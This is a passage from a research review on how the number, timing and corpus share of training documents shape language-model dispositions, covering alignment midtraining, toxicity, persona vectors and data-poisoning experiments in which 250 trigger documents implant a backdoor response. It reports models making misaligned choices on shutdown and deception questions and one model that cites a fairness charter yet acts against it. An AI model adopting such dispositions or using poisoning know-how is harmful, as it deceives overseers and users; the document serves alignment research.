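The model trained on bad examples had not reached a ceiling on misaligned choices. When Tice and colleagues added a tenth as many of the same documents, but only late in training, misaligned choices rose to between 67% and 74% on the matched questions. Good examples still had a larger effect than bad ones. When each kind was added only during midtraining, the good examples divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about 13, and the bad examples multiplied them by about 2.5.

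One likely reason is that the corpus already contained a lot of text about misbehaving AI, from science fiction to safety research, and little about AI systems that resist temptation. Nobody has measured the real counts, but if, for illustration, there were 10 million documents of the first kind and 100,000 of the second, adding 7 million to each would multiply the first by 1.7 and the second by 71. If a disposition depends on the logarithm of the count, as recall of facts roughly does, the second addition would have about eight times the effect. This explanation can't be complete, because a tenth of the bad examples had a larger effect when they came late in training.

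The 51% figure may be unreliable. That model's misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of bad examples stayed the same. Tice and colleagues can't explain the drop. They could train each model only once, and their error bars cover differences between eight ways of presenting a question, not between training runs, so a gap of 6 points could be due to chance.

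All four models then went through the same post-training, which changed their order. The test prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the matched questions, the ordinary model now made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with only 21% for the model trained throughout on bad examples. The model trained on good examples was still best, at 9%.

### When more of a trait makes it easier to remove

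A similar reversal appeared in an experiment with natural text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They varied the posts' share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points and trained two models at each step. An automated service rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

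Before any post-training, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan posts in the corpus, up to 20%. With 10% of the corpus from 4chan, it rose from 41 to 50 on one set of prompts and from 31 to 46 on another. We would expect this if a disposition depends on document counts, but toxicity is partly a matter of vocabulary, which makes it more like a style than honesty is.

Post-training changed the relation. The table shows toxicity on the first set of prompts after training on example answers and after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

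| Share of corpus from 4chan | After example answers | After preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

After preference training, the models trained on some toxic text were less toxic than the model trained on almost none. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. In support of this, they found that a simple classifier could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 25% 4chan posts than from those of a model trained with none. Tice and colleagues think their bad examples may have had the same effect.

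If so, adding documents can strengthen a trait in a pretrained model but weaken it in the finished assistant. Someone comparing assistants would find that those trained on more toxic text were less toxic, and might wrongly conclude that the text had no effect.

### A curve for an invented motive

Tice and colleagues compared only one dose of each kind of document with none. Baines and colleagues varied the dose much more widely, using the invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew, and control models on the same amount of unrelated text.

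All the models then learned to follow instructions and trained on 8,192 examples of the task. In these examples the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive. The test used voyages where the two motives lead to different crews. The table shows how often models chose the charter's crew after training on charter documents, with the control models' figures in brackets.

| Tokens of charter documents | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air (110B) |
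|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11% (12%) | 18% (21%) | – | – |
| 5 million | 11% (10%) | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | – |
| 19–20 million | – | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | 84% (53%) |
| 50 million | 12% (9%) | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | – |
| 190 million | – | – | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | – | – | – | 89% (no control) |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, the charter motive grew by about 28 points for each tenfold increase in documents. In GLM it stopped growing somewhere below 190 million tokens, although the 20-million-token run used an earlier training recipe and isn't strictly comparable. The documents about cheap crews also affected GLM, which chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after 190 million tokens of them, compared with 55% for its control.

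The control models give an estimate of the noise, because they had no charter documents at any dose. Their figures should be about equal within each column, but they range from 18% to 29% for the 12B model and from 26% to 43% for the 27B model. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, so the sampling error is only about one percentage point. Most of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs, and Baines and colleagues did only one run for nearly every figure. The rise in the 12B model is well outside this noise. The 27B model's lead over the control was 36 points at 50 million tokens and 32 at 190 million, so it is not clear that the extra documents added anything.

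No dose of documents about the charter's rules changed the smallest model's behaviour, although it could learn the rules from examples. When it trained on examples that only the charter could explain, it chose the right crew about 95% of the time.

The curve also depends on the later training. Before training on the 8,192 examples, the 12B model chose the charter's crew between 29% and 38% of the time, and the rate did not rise with doses above 5 million. So the larger doses mainly affected which motive the model learned from the ambiguous examples.

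### Against 164 contrary examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. GLM's rate of charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. In the model trained on documents about cheap crews, the rate of cheapest choices fell from 92% to 46%. The 164 examples contain at most about 200,000 tokens, compared with 190 million in the documents.

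More documents gave little protection against contrary examples. With a billion tokens of charter documents, GLM chose the charter's crew only 17% of the time after training on those examples. Examples that favoured the charter could also have much of the same effect as the documents. A 12B control model trained on no charter documents reached 65% after 164 such examples, the same rate that 50 million tokens of documents had produced.

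The examples had an advantage in this comparison because they had the same form as the test and came last. They were also the only examples that distinguished the two motives, so even a few carried a lot of information. Still, the comparison shows that the number of documents expressing a motive can be a very poor guide to behaviour if a small amount of later data bears on the same choice.

After the contrary examples, the model no longer acted like a charter-following clerk, but it kept almost all its knowledge of the charter, the facts about such clerks and much of the way they talk. It answered questions about the rules as well as before, recited them on request and still endorsed following rules over making money.

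### Rules the model never saw applied

To test whether a disposition taught through documents extends to situations that no example shows, Baines and colleagues trained models on all seven of the charter's rules for choosing crews, then used task examples that depended on only five. All the models learned those five. On voyages decided by the other two rules, charter documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the 27B Gemma model.

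Even this modest transfer depended partly on worked cases in the documents. About half of the charter documents walked through a decision, and the rest only discussed the rules. When the researchers replaced the worked cases about the two missing rules with an equal amount of discussion, the gains shrank in both models.

A broader version of the experiment removed worked cases for every rule from the 12B model's documents. With the usual mixture, 50 million tokens had raised charter choices from 22% to 65%, but with discussion alone they rose only to 37%. By contrast, removing worked cases hardly affected the model trained on documents about cheap crews, which chose the cheapest crew 79% of the time instead of 81%. The model may have already known what it means to choose the cheapest option, so that a description of the motive was enough, whereas it had to learn the charter's rules from the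 documents. But the control already chose the cheapest crew 69% of the time, so any difference would have been hard to see.

A second invented setting gave a worse result. The researchers trained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, and then on coding examples that used four of them. The models used those four rules more, but they used the other four less and less as the training on coding examples went on.

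### When a larger dose works less well

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested more doses than anyone else here. They wanted to train a model on harmful advice without making it harmful in general. Their documents described AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, named by an invented word. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, and later on harmful advice with a prompt saying it was in the special mode. They then tested the model without using the invented word.

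Without the documents, the model gave harmful answers to 49% of new requests for advice and misbehaved in 41% of broader tests. The researchers tried nine amounts, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The smallest had little effect. Misbehaviour was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 26% on advice and 19% on the broader tests, but rose to 38% and 26% at 1.8 billion. The increase on advice is probably not due to chance, since another model trained on a different 300 million tokens of such documents gave harmful answers to 21% of the requests.

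O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model learns from each document both what misbehaviour looks like and that it belongs to the special mode. With enough of these documents, the first lesson may outweigh the second, though they have not tested this. If they are right, the reversal comes from the documents' mixed message, and we shouldn't expect it from documents that simply show an AI behaving well.

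The researchers also tried documents with harmless subjects, including an AI that relates everything to baking when it is in the special mode. These lowered misbehaviour by an average of 9 points on advice and 13 on the broader tests, so part of the effect did not come from what the other documents said about unsafe behaviour.

### Documents compared with questions and answers

Counts of training documents are harder to interpret because the form of the text can also affect what a model learns. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. They trained one version on documents such as institutional reports, which present concern for animals as part of competent decision-making, and another on questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 open-ended questions, the version trained on documents scored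 77%, compared with 40% for the version trained on questions and answers.

The two versions learned from very unequal amounts of text, so this result is weaker evidence for documents than it appears. The first version learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million, because the training program counted only the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. Those figures imply about 2,600 answers, roughly the same as the number of documents, but the documents supplied 27 times as many tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of form from the effect of quantity. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents and judged the answers, so its scores may have favored its own way of writing about animals.

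The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Results from a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, also give less reason to prefer documents. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) found in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* that fine-tuning this model on chats instilled traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations.

### What shape is the curve?

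The evidence best supports a curve that rises with the logarithm of the amount of text and then levels off. The rise appears in the 12B Gemma model and the plateau in GLM. Tice and colleagues also found that models usually reached their final rate of misaligned choices fairly early in midtraining, so they might have needed much less text. The curve resembles the one for facts, but each model was tested at only three or four doses, with one run at each, so an S-shaped curve or a sudden threshold would fit almost as well. The smallest Gemma model could be below such a threshold or unable to learn this way at all.

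The sample charter documents are several hundred tokens long, so 50 million tokens would be on the order of 70,000 documents, similar to the 40,000 that Slocum and colleagues used to implant one false claim thoroughly. This doesn't mean that dispositions and facts need equal exposure, because the charter was unfamiliar and had several rules, while a disposition such as politeness is already present throughout the corpus.

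Synthetic documents probably also have more effect per token than natural ones. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues used 881 million tokens of fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than their usual documents, which describe an AI making exactly the kind of decision in the test. A search for text about good AI would count both kinds of document. The stories are mostly plot and scenery, and their low-stakes kindness may not carry over to questions about shutdown and deception.

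Choosing between two written options is also a weak test of a disposition. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up Tice and colleagues' work with more realistic tests. According to Baines and colleagues, it found no clear improvement in chats or in tasks where the model acts as an agent, and the effects tended to disappear after a model was trained to reason at length.

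None of these experiments shows whether sycophancy grows stronger with more examples, because none varied the amount of text in which someone gives up a correct answer to please another person. Tice and colleagues included questions about sycophancy among their 4,174 but reported only one overall score.

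## Does it matter when in training those documents appear?

If only the number of documents mattered, a thousand stories about honest machines would affect a model equally in the first week of training and the last. Timing therefore tests a pure count theory. To put the test more exactly, give each document a weight w that depends on when it appears:

effective exposure = w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ)

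Here n is the number of documents, and t₁ is when in training the first one appears. If only the count matters, every document has weight 1 and effective exposure is n. But models gradually forget facts, so for facts a recent document should weigh more than an old one. Dispositions might work the same way, or early documents might weigh more for them, if what a model learns first shapes how it learns the rest.

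### A tenth of the documents, at the end

Some of Tice and colleagues' models had synthetic documents throughout training, about 5.5 billion tokens in all, while others had them only late. One late version had 500 million tokens of them scattered through midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the text. Another had the same 500 million in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

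The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice on questions with matching documents. The post-training figures come from prompts without an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, so they differ from the figures given earlier for the same models.

| Synthetic documents | Placement | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
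| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misbehaving AI | Final 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, later documents had larger effects, even though there were far fewer of them. We would expect this if recent documents have more influence. But post-training undid more of the late effects. During post-training, misaligned choices rose by 14 points in the model with good examples at the end and by 4 points in the model with good examples throughout. The two finished at 15.2% and 13.2%, and a gap of 2 points means little when each figure comes from a single training run. Among models whose ordinary data contained little text about AI, the order reversed,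 with 11.9% for good examples at the end and 15.6% for good examples throughout.

A tenth of the documents worked nearly as well as all of them. This seems to be evidence against the theory that only the number of documents matters, but a plateau in the effect would also explain it. If 500 million tokens are enough for the full effect, the other 5 billion add nothing, whenever they appear.

The two late placements are a fairer comparison because they used the same documents. The good examples worked better at the very end, with 15.2% misaligned choices compared with 24.2% for the other late placement. But they also made up half of the text in that final stage, so either their concentration or their timing could explain the gap. The bad examples had almost the same effect in both placements.

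The bad examples made the finished assistant make misaligned choices more often only when they came late in training. Again, timing may not be the reason, because the model given bad examples throughout training saw eleven times as many, and the larger number may have made the trait easier for post-training to remove, as with the 4chan posts.

Late documents can also change a model more because of the learning rate, which sets how much the training program adjusts the model after each batch. Tice and colleagues let it fall to 0.000012 by the end of pretraining, then raised it to 0.000225 near the start of each late stage. A document seen after that rise could change the model much more than the same document seen at the end of pretraining.

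### The same reflections, throughout or late

Minder and colleagues removed one of these difficulties by keeping the amount of synthetic text the same. Their reflections follow a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, dignity and the use of power. In one version, the reflections appeared throughout pretraining. In another, the model first trained on the same documents without reflections, then trained on them again in the final stage, now with reflections and with the loss computed only on those reflections. By the end, both models had trained on the same tokens.

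All the models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers express the constitution's values. They faced three kinds of test:

- **Constitution questions.** Each describes a situation and offers four actions, one of which fits the constitution. In one, a town wants more households to join a composting scheme. The right answer is to share data on its benefits. The wrong ones include shaming the households that haven't joined.
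- **Moral dilemmas.** An AI might find, for example, that someone fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must choose whether to report it. None of the training text targeted these dilemmas.
- **Harmful requests.** Eight sets of prompts try to get the model to help with something dangerous, some of them by persuasion or role-play.

At 3 billion parameters, the model with reflections throughout pretraining answered 66.7% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for an untreated model. Adding reflections only late in training made little difference to this score. On the dilemmas, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky action about 19 points less often than the model with late reflections, which did no better than the untreated model. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the priorities implied by its choices, while learning and creativity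 ranked highest for the other two models.

On harmful requests, however, late reflections worked at least as well as reflections throughout training. A theory that gives each document a single weight based on its timing can't easily explain why the same two models were about equal on one test and far apart on another. The weights must at least depend on which behaviour is being measured.

Later training also affected the two behaviours differently. Minder and colleagues trained the finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them became worse at the value tests, but those trained on reflections throughout pretraining still did better than the rest. Every model also became much less resistant to harmful requests, and the success rate for one set of direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both behaviours.

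### Is it really the timing?

The advantage of including reflections throughout pretraining was greater for the larger models. On the dilemmas, it was only about 4 points for the models with 1.7 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate the benefits of starting early. That could be right, but they tested only two sizes, and the larger models also trained on five times as much text and about five times as many reflections. Any of these differences could have widened the gap. Their error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs.

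Besides timing, the two versions differed in what the model learned to predict. When reflections appeared throughout pretraining, the model learned to predict each document and the reflection on it together. In the late version, it had already trained on the document and now learned to predict only the reflection.

In one of their smaller experiments, Minder and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout, but left the text of harmful documents out of the loss. This model did little better on the constitution questions than the untreated model. So part of the benefit may come from learning a text and a judgement on it at the same time, rather than from learning the judgement early. Someone could test this by adding reflections to new documents in the final stage and training on both.

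### Why the two experiments point different ways

Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in training can work almost as well as documents included throughout, but Minder and colleagues found that reflections added late had no effect on values.

| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Added text | Documents about an AI facing decisions like those in the test | Short moral reflections on ordinary web pages |
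| Late synthetic text | 0.5 billion tokens | 2.7 billion tokens |
| Late amount as a share of the full amount | About a tenth | All of it |
| Post-training | General assistant data | Answers that express the same values as the reflections |

Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement between Minder's and Tice's results. The benefit of starting early grew with model size in Minder's experiment, so Tice's larger models should have shown more of it. The amount of late synthetic text doesn't explain it either, since Minder's late stage had over five times as much as Tice's.

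How closely the training text matches the test is a more plausible explanation. Tice's documents match it closely, whereas Minder's reflections comment on whatever the web page is about, so a model has to work out general values and apply them to unfamiliar dilemmas. Text seen late in training may be enough to teach a particular response, but a model may need to see broad values in many contexts to learn them. The results on harmful requests fit this idea, since refusal is a fairly specific response that post-training also taught directly.

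This explanation came after the results, and the experiments differ in several other ways. Both groups have released their models and test questions, so an easy check would be to give each group's questions to the other's models. If Minder's late models did well on Tice's questions, the likely reason for the disagreement would be how much the test questions differ from the training text.

Neither group tested documents that appear only early in training. In both experiments, "throughout" includes the final stages, so the results don't show whether early documents alone would have lasting effects.

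*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models received sample refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Before that point they saw only safe text, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

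Sam and colleagues infer that timing matters as well as quantity, because models with more of the safety data were not consistently safer. But this assumes that adding more of the data can't make a model less safe. In the experiment with invented words for a special mode, misbehaviour rose again at the largest doses. If the safety data had a similar effect, quantity alone could explain why a middle starting point did best. A clearer test would put the same documents in the first half of one training run and the second half of another.

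### When a model first represents a trait

Researchers can also study timing by looking inside a model during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 snapshots of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. As before, each vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it writes with a trait and with its opposite. But a model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow instructions such as "be evil", so the prompts described a character called Alex, who was malicious in one version and kind in the other. Each prompt ended with the start of a situation for the model to continue, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". There were 20 situations and five pairs of descriptions for each trait.

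To check that a vector v captured the trait, they added it to the model's activations h while the model wrote about new situations:

h ← h + c × μ × v / |v|

Here μ is the typical size of the activations, and c sets the strength of the push. If the text now shows more of the trait, the vector works.

Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have formed even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The early vectors could also steer the finished assistant, even though the earliest pointed in quite a different direction from those at the end of pretraining (their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Results were broadly similar in Apertus, whose first available snapshot comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, except that most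 of its earlier vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

The first 0.22% of OLMo 3's training mix is still roughly 8.6 million documents, out of about 3.9 billion. If only one in 1,000 of those showed a trait, the model would already have trained on about 8,600 examples of it. In OLMo-7B, the representation of a factual relation became reliably linear once subject and object had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. Persona vectors could therefore form this early even if learning depends on the number of examples, as long as the traits are common.

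The four traits appeared at different times. Evil could be steered at close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while steering for humour barely worked by the end of pretraining. Sycophancy and impoliteness also differed in when steering began to work and how strong it became. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order to how common each trait is in the training text and how simple it is to express, and describe evil as "shallow and ubiquitous online".

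They give no measurements of how common the traits are to support this, and they leave the question of which data form the vectors to later work. With only four traits, the two explanations could be made to fit almost any order. Humour may also appear late partly because of the method, since researchers can't extract a vector for it until the model writes passages that the judge rates as funny. OLMo 3's training data is public, so researchers could estimate how often each trait appears in it and compare the estimates with the order.

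### Representing a trait and showing it

A persona vector shows that a model can represent a trait, but not that the model has a disposition, meaning a tendency to display the trait without being asked.

OLMo 3 had a vector that could steer it towards evil well before the end of pretraining, but when pretraining ended, its ordinary continuations of neutral situations scored only 1.5 out of 100 for evil. Adding the vector raised the score by about 11 points. Post-training changed how strongly such vectors worked without removing them. Training on example answers made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, and preference training made it harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy.

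Minder's models also differed much less in behaviour before post-training than after it. At the end of pretraining, the model trained with reflections throughout chose the risky action in dilemmas only 2.8 points less often than the untreated model. After post-training, the difference was 18.2 points. Most of this gain appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same values, and not when Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same prompts.

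Post-training still drew on what the model had learned in pretraining. Minder and colleagues removed every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution from the post-training data. The model that saw reflections throughout pretraining still cited those articles about 21% as often as usual, while the model pretrained without reflections never did.

Sam and colleagues found a similar separation. The earlier they introduced the safety data, the more accurately a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful text using the model's activations. Yet introducing the data at the very beginning did not give the safest output under ordinary text generation. It did so only when they had trained the model to predict a warning tag in harmful text and then used a program that discarded continuations likely to lead to that tag.

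A model can use a principle in its reasoning and then act against it. Baines and colleagues trained one model on documents about the fairness charter, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the fairest crew was also the cheapest. When the fairest crew was not the cheapest, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest.

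## Does the number of documents matter, or their share of the corpus?

Most experiments on dispositions can't separate the effect of the documents' number from that of their share, because they changed both at once. For example, Tice and colleagues added 7 million documents about well-behaved AI, which raised both the number of such documents and their share of the training data.

The number of documents that express a trait and their share of the corpus rise and fall together unless the rest of the corpus changes. If a developer adds unrelated text until the corpus is ten times as large, the number of these documents stays the same, but their share falls to a tenth of what it was. If share matters, the trait should weaken, and restoring it would take ten times as many documents that express it. If only number matters, the extra text should make no difference.

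### The same 250 documents in small and large models

The best evidence that the number of documents matters, rather than their share of the corpus, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that included 100, 250 or 500 documents showing a narrow response to a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, running every combination three times, which is far more repetition than most of the studies of dispositions had.

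In every model, 250 documents were enough to instil the response and 100 were not, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much other text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of all training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The smallest model needed between 100 and 250 documents, so if every model needed the same share, the largest would have needed between about 2,200 and 5,500.

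### The same passages in a larger corpus

Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization, by contrast, depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. They inserted the same texts into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion, and trained models on each. The smaller corpus was the first part of the larger one, so the surrounding text was of the same kind. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus had memorized less on nearly every test.

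Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues found the same with test questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They measured how much better a model did on questions from its training data than on similar questions it had never seen. They counted training in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question gave an advantage of 18 percentage points after twice the Chinchilla amount of training. After 15 times that amount, the advantage was too small to detect.

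The cause seems to be forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only early in training, the model's advantage on them faded as training continued. The advantage was gone after the model had trained on other text totaling about five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, even for questions inserted 144 times.

Wei and colleagues' results on timing suggest that neither number nor share is quite the right measure. They trained billion-parameter models with the same insertions in a corpus of the same size, but varied when the insertions appeared. A model given them only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model given them throughout. As with facts, the right measure is probably how much other training comes between one exposure and the next.

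### Do the two results conflict?

These results conflict much less than they seem to, because Souly's larger models had more parameters as well as more training text. The extra text should weaken the effect of 250 documents, but larger models learn more from each exposure.

Earlier results on facts show how closely these effects could cancel. The frequency at which models began to learn invented biographies fell with model size P as P^(−1.15). In Souly's main comparison, the amount of training text grew in proportion to P. If the same rule held for a trigger phrase, then:

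documents needed ∝ (training text) × (threshold frequency) ∝ P × P^(−1.15) = P^(−0.15)

A model 22 times larger would need about a third fewer documents, so even if only frequency mattered, nearly the same number could work at every size.

The cancellation may be less exact for other kinds of content. In Wei and colleagues' larger corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model learned about as much from 16 copies of a passage from an obscure book as the 1-billion-parameter model did from 64. At those counts, both models had a lower loss on a passage from the training data than on an unseen one about 73% of the time. If this one pair of scores is representative, the number needed would nearly triple over Souly's range of sizes.

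Bordt and colleagues tested the effect of increasing model size and the amount of training text together. The table shows the models' advantage, in percentage points, on questions that appeared in the training data.

| Parameters | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

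The amount of text grew about 13-fold from the first row to the last, yet the advantage from 4 or 12 copies rose and then levelled off. The last column falls only because every model correctly answered about 96% of the questions with 144 copies, while larger models did better on unseen questions, which left less room for an advantage. With the training text fixed at 7 billion tokens, the advantage from four copies rose from 5 points for the smallest model to 20 for the largest. Diluting a fixed number of copies in more text weakens their effect, but a larger model can make up for this.

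### Changing the amount of text but not the model

Souly's main comparison therefore can't show whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus matters. Souly and colleagues came closer with a smaller set of runs, in which they trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. For a given model size, the response was about equally strong whatever the amount of text.

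In these runs, the model trained on the double-size corpus learned the response from 250 documents, while the model trained on the half-size corpus failed to learn it from 100, even though those 100 made up a larger share of their corpus. The 100 documents were as common as 200 would be in the standard corpus, and the 250 were only as common as 125. If share decided the outcome, the model with 100 documents should have learned the response more easily.

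This is good evidence that a model's learning of this kind of behaviour doesn't depend only on the documents' share of the corpus. But the models with double the text also trained for four times as long as those with half, and Huang and colleagues found that better-trained models memorize more from the same exposure. Longer training could therefore have hidden some of the effect of dilution.

Some of the conflict remains. Spreading 250 documents through four times as much text did not noticeably weaken the response, but spreading Wei's insertions through five times as much text weakened memorization.

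The doses may explain part of it. By the end of training, the models with 250 or 500 documents scored more than four times Souly's cut-off for success, and those with 100 failed. The study tested no dose in between, where a little dilution might have turned success into failure. Wei's insertions show a similar ceiling. With 256 copies, the loss separated training passages from unseen ones almost perfectly even in the larger corpus, so dilution is much easier to see at 16 or 64 copies.

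The length of training probably explains less. Souly's longest runs used twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which may have been too little for much forgetting, while the effect Bordt measured disappeared at 15 times that amount. But Wei's 8-billion-parameter model already memorized less at 3.7 times that amount than at about 0.7 times.

### A hypothesis about competing text

Another possible explanation is that ordinary text contains many counterexamples to a general disposition but few to a response triggered by a rare phrase. Ordinary text presumably contains almost no evidence about what should follow the phrase, so the documents that show the response remain nearly the only evidence however large the corpus grows. But every conversation in which someone politely holds to a correct answer is a counterexample to a disposition such as sycophancy, and a larger corpus contains more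 of those conversations.

This is a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it directly in pretraining. It can be made more exact with the conditional rates used earlier for counting dispositions. Let n be the number of added documents in which a speaker shows the trait, and m the number of other documents in which a similar speaker has the chance to show it. If those other speakers show it at a rate r, then:

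expected rate = (n + r × m) / (n + m)

Suppose someone adds 10,000 documents to a corpus, and the rest of the corpus later grows tenfold.

| Trait | Competing documents at first (m) | Rate in them (r) | Expected rate at first | Expected rate after growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to a unique cue | 0 | – | 100% | 100% |
| General | 10,000 | 10% | 55% | 18% |

The formula describes the proportions that training pushes a model toward, but the model needs enough exposures to get close to them. That would explain why 100 documents failed even when no other documents competed with them. On this account, the number of documents determines whether a model learns a cued response at all, and their share among competing documents determines how often it shows a general trait. Their share of the whole corpus would matter only as a rough proxy for their share among competing documents.

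Some evidence fits this. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding ordinary examples during fine-tuning could remove a trait that wasn't tied to a cue, but leave or even strengthen one that was. The 164 contrary examples that overturned the fairness charter also fit, because they concerned exactly the same choice as the documents. However, they also came last, which could explain their effect.

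A preference between brands is an intermediate case, because the brand names act as cues but also appear in plenty of ordinary text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that such a preference grew with the share of slanted text. At the lowest share, it was also stronger in larger models, which had seen more of that text. The amount of slanted text may therefore matter as well as its share, though the larger models may instead have learned more from each example.

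The general quality of a model's predictions is at the other extreme from a trigger phrase, since every document in the corpus bears on it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, predict how it suffers when a share ε of the training data is corrupted:

relative increase in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × ε^a

C is a constant. In the simplified model, the exponent a is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data stays in proportion to the size of the model, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. q is higher when extreme examples are rarer. If q is 4, diluting the corrupted data to half its share should reduce the damage by about 37% in the first case and 65% in the second. But the theory is formulated in terms of share, so it can't show that share matters more than the number of documents.

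### Problems for the hypothesis

The hypothesis does not easily account for the result it is supposed to explain. A book passage also has a unique cue, its own opening words, and Wei and colleagues had removed web documents that matched the inserted text. Nothing in the corpus competed with the right continuation, yet dilution still weakened memorization. The experiments on the critical share for facts used invented biographies, which had no competition either, and models failed to learn them when the biographies made up too small a share of the training data.

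So a lack of competing text can't be enough to protect something from dilution. A simpler explanation for Souly's result may be that the response is easy to learn. All 250 documents teach the same response, which a model has to store only once, while each passage or biography contains its own details. The model may learn the response so quickly that forgetting between exposures hardly matters. If so, a simple general trait might also resist dilution, while a complicated response to a cue might not.

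Competing documents also don't all count equally. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would favour the correct answer half the time. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better, but one with 86 million favoured it 59% of the time. Correct answers presumably follow a common rule, which makes them easier to learn than random errors. Documents that show a consistent habit of flattery might similarly outweigh a larger number that disagree with it in unrelated ways.

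### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would keep the model size and the number of added documents fixed and vary the size of the rest of the corpus. The added documents could demonstrate a trait such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. One set would show a speaker giving in to everyone, and an equally large set would show the speaker giving in only to people who mention an invented town that appears nowhere else in the corpus.

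Researchers would then enlarge the corpus in two ways. One adds unrelated text, such as weather records. The other adds the same amount of text in which speakers hold to correct answers, without mentioning the town. The explanations predict different results:

| What matters | General trait, unrelated text added | General trait, competing text added | Cued trait, either kind added |
|---|---|---|---|
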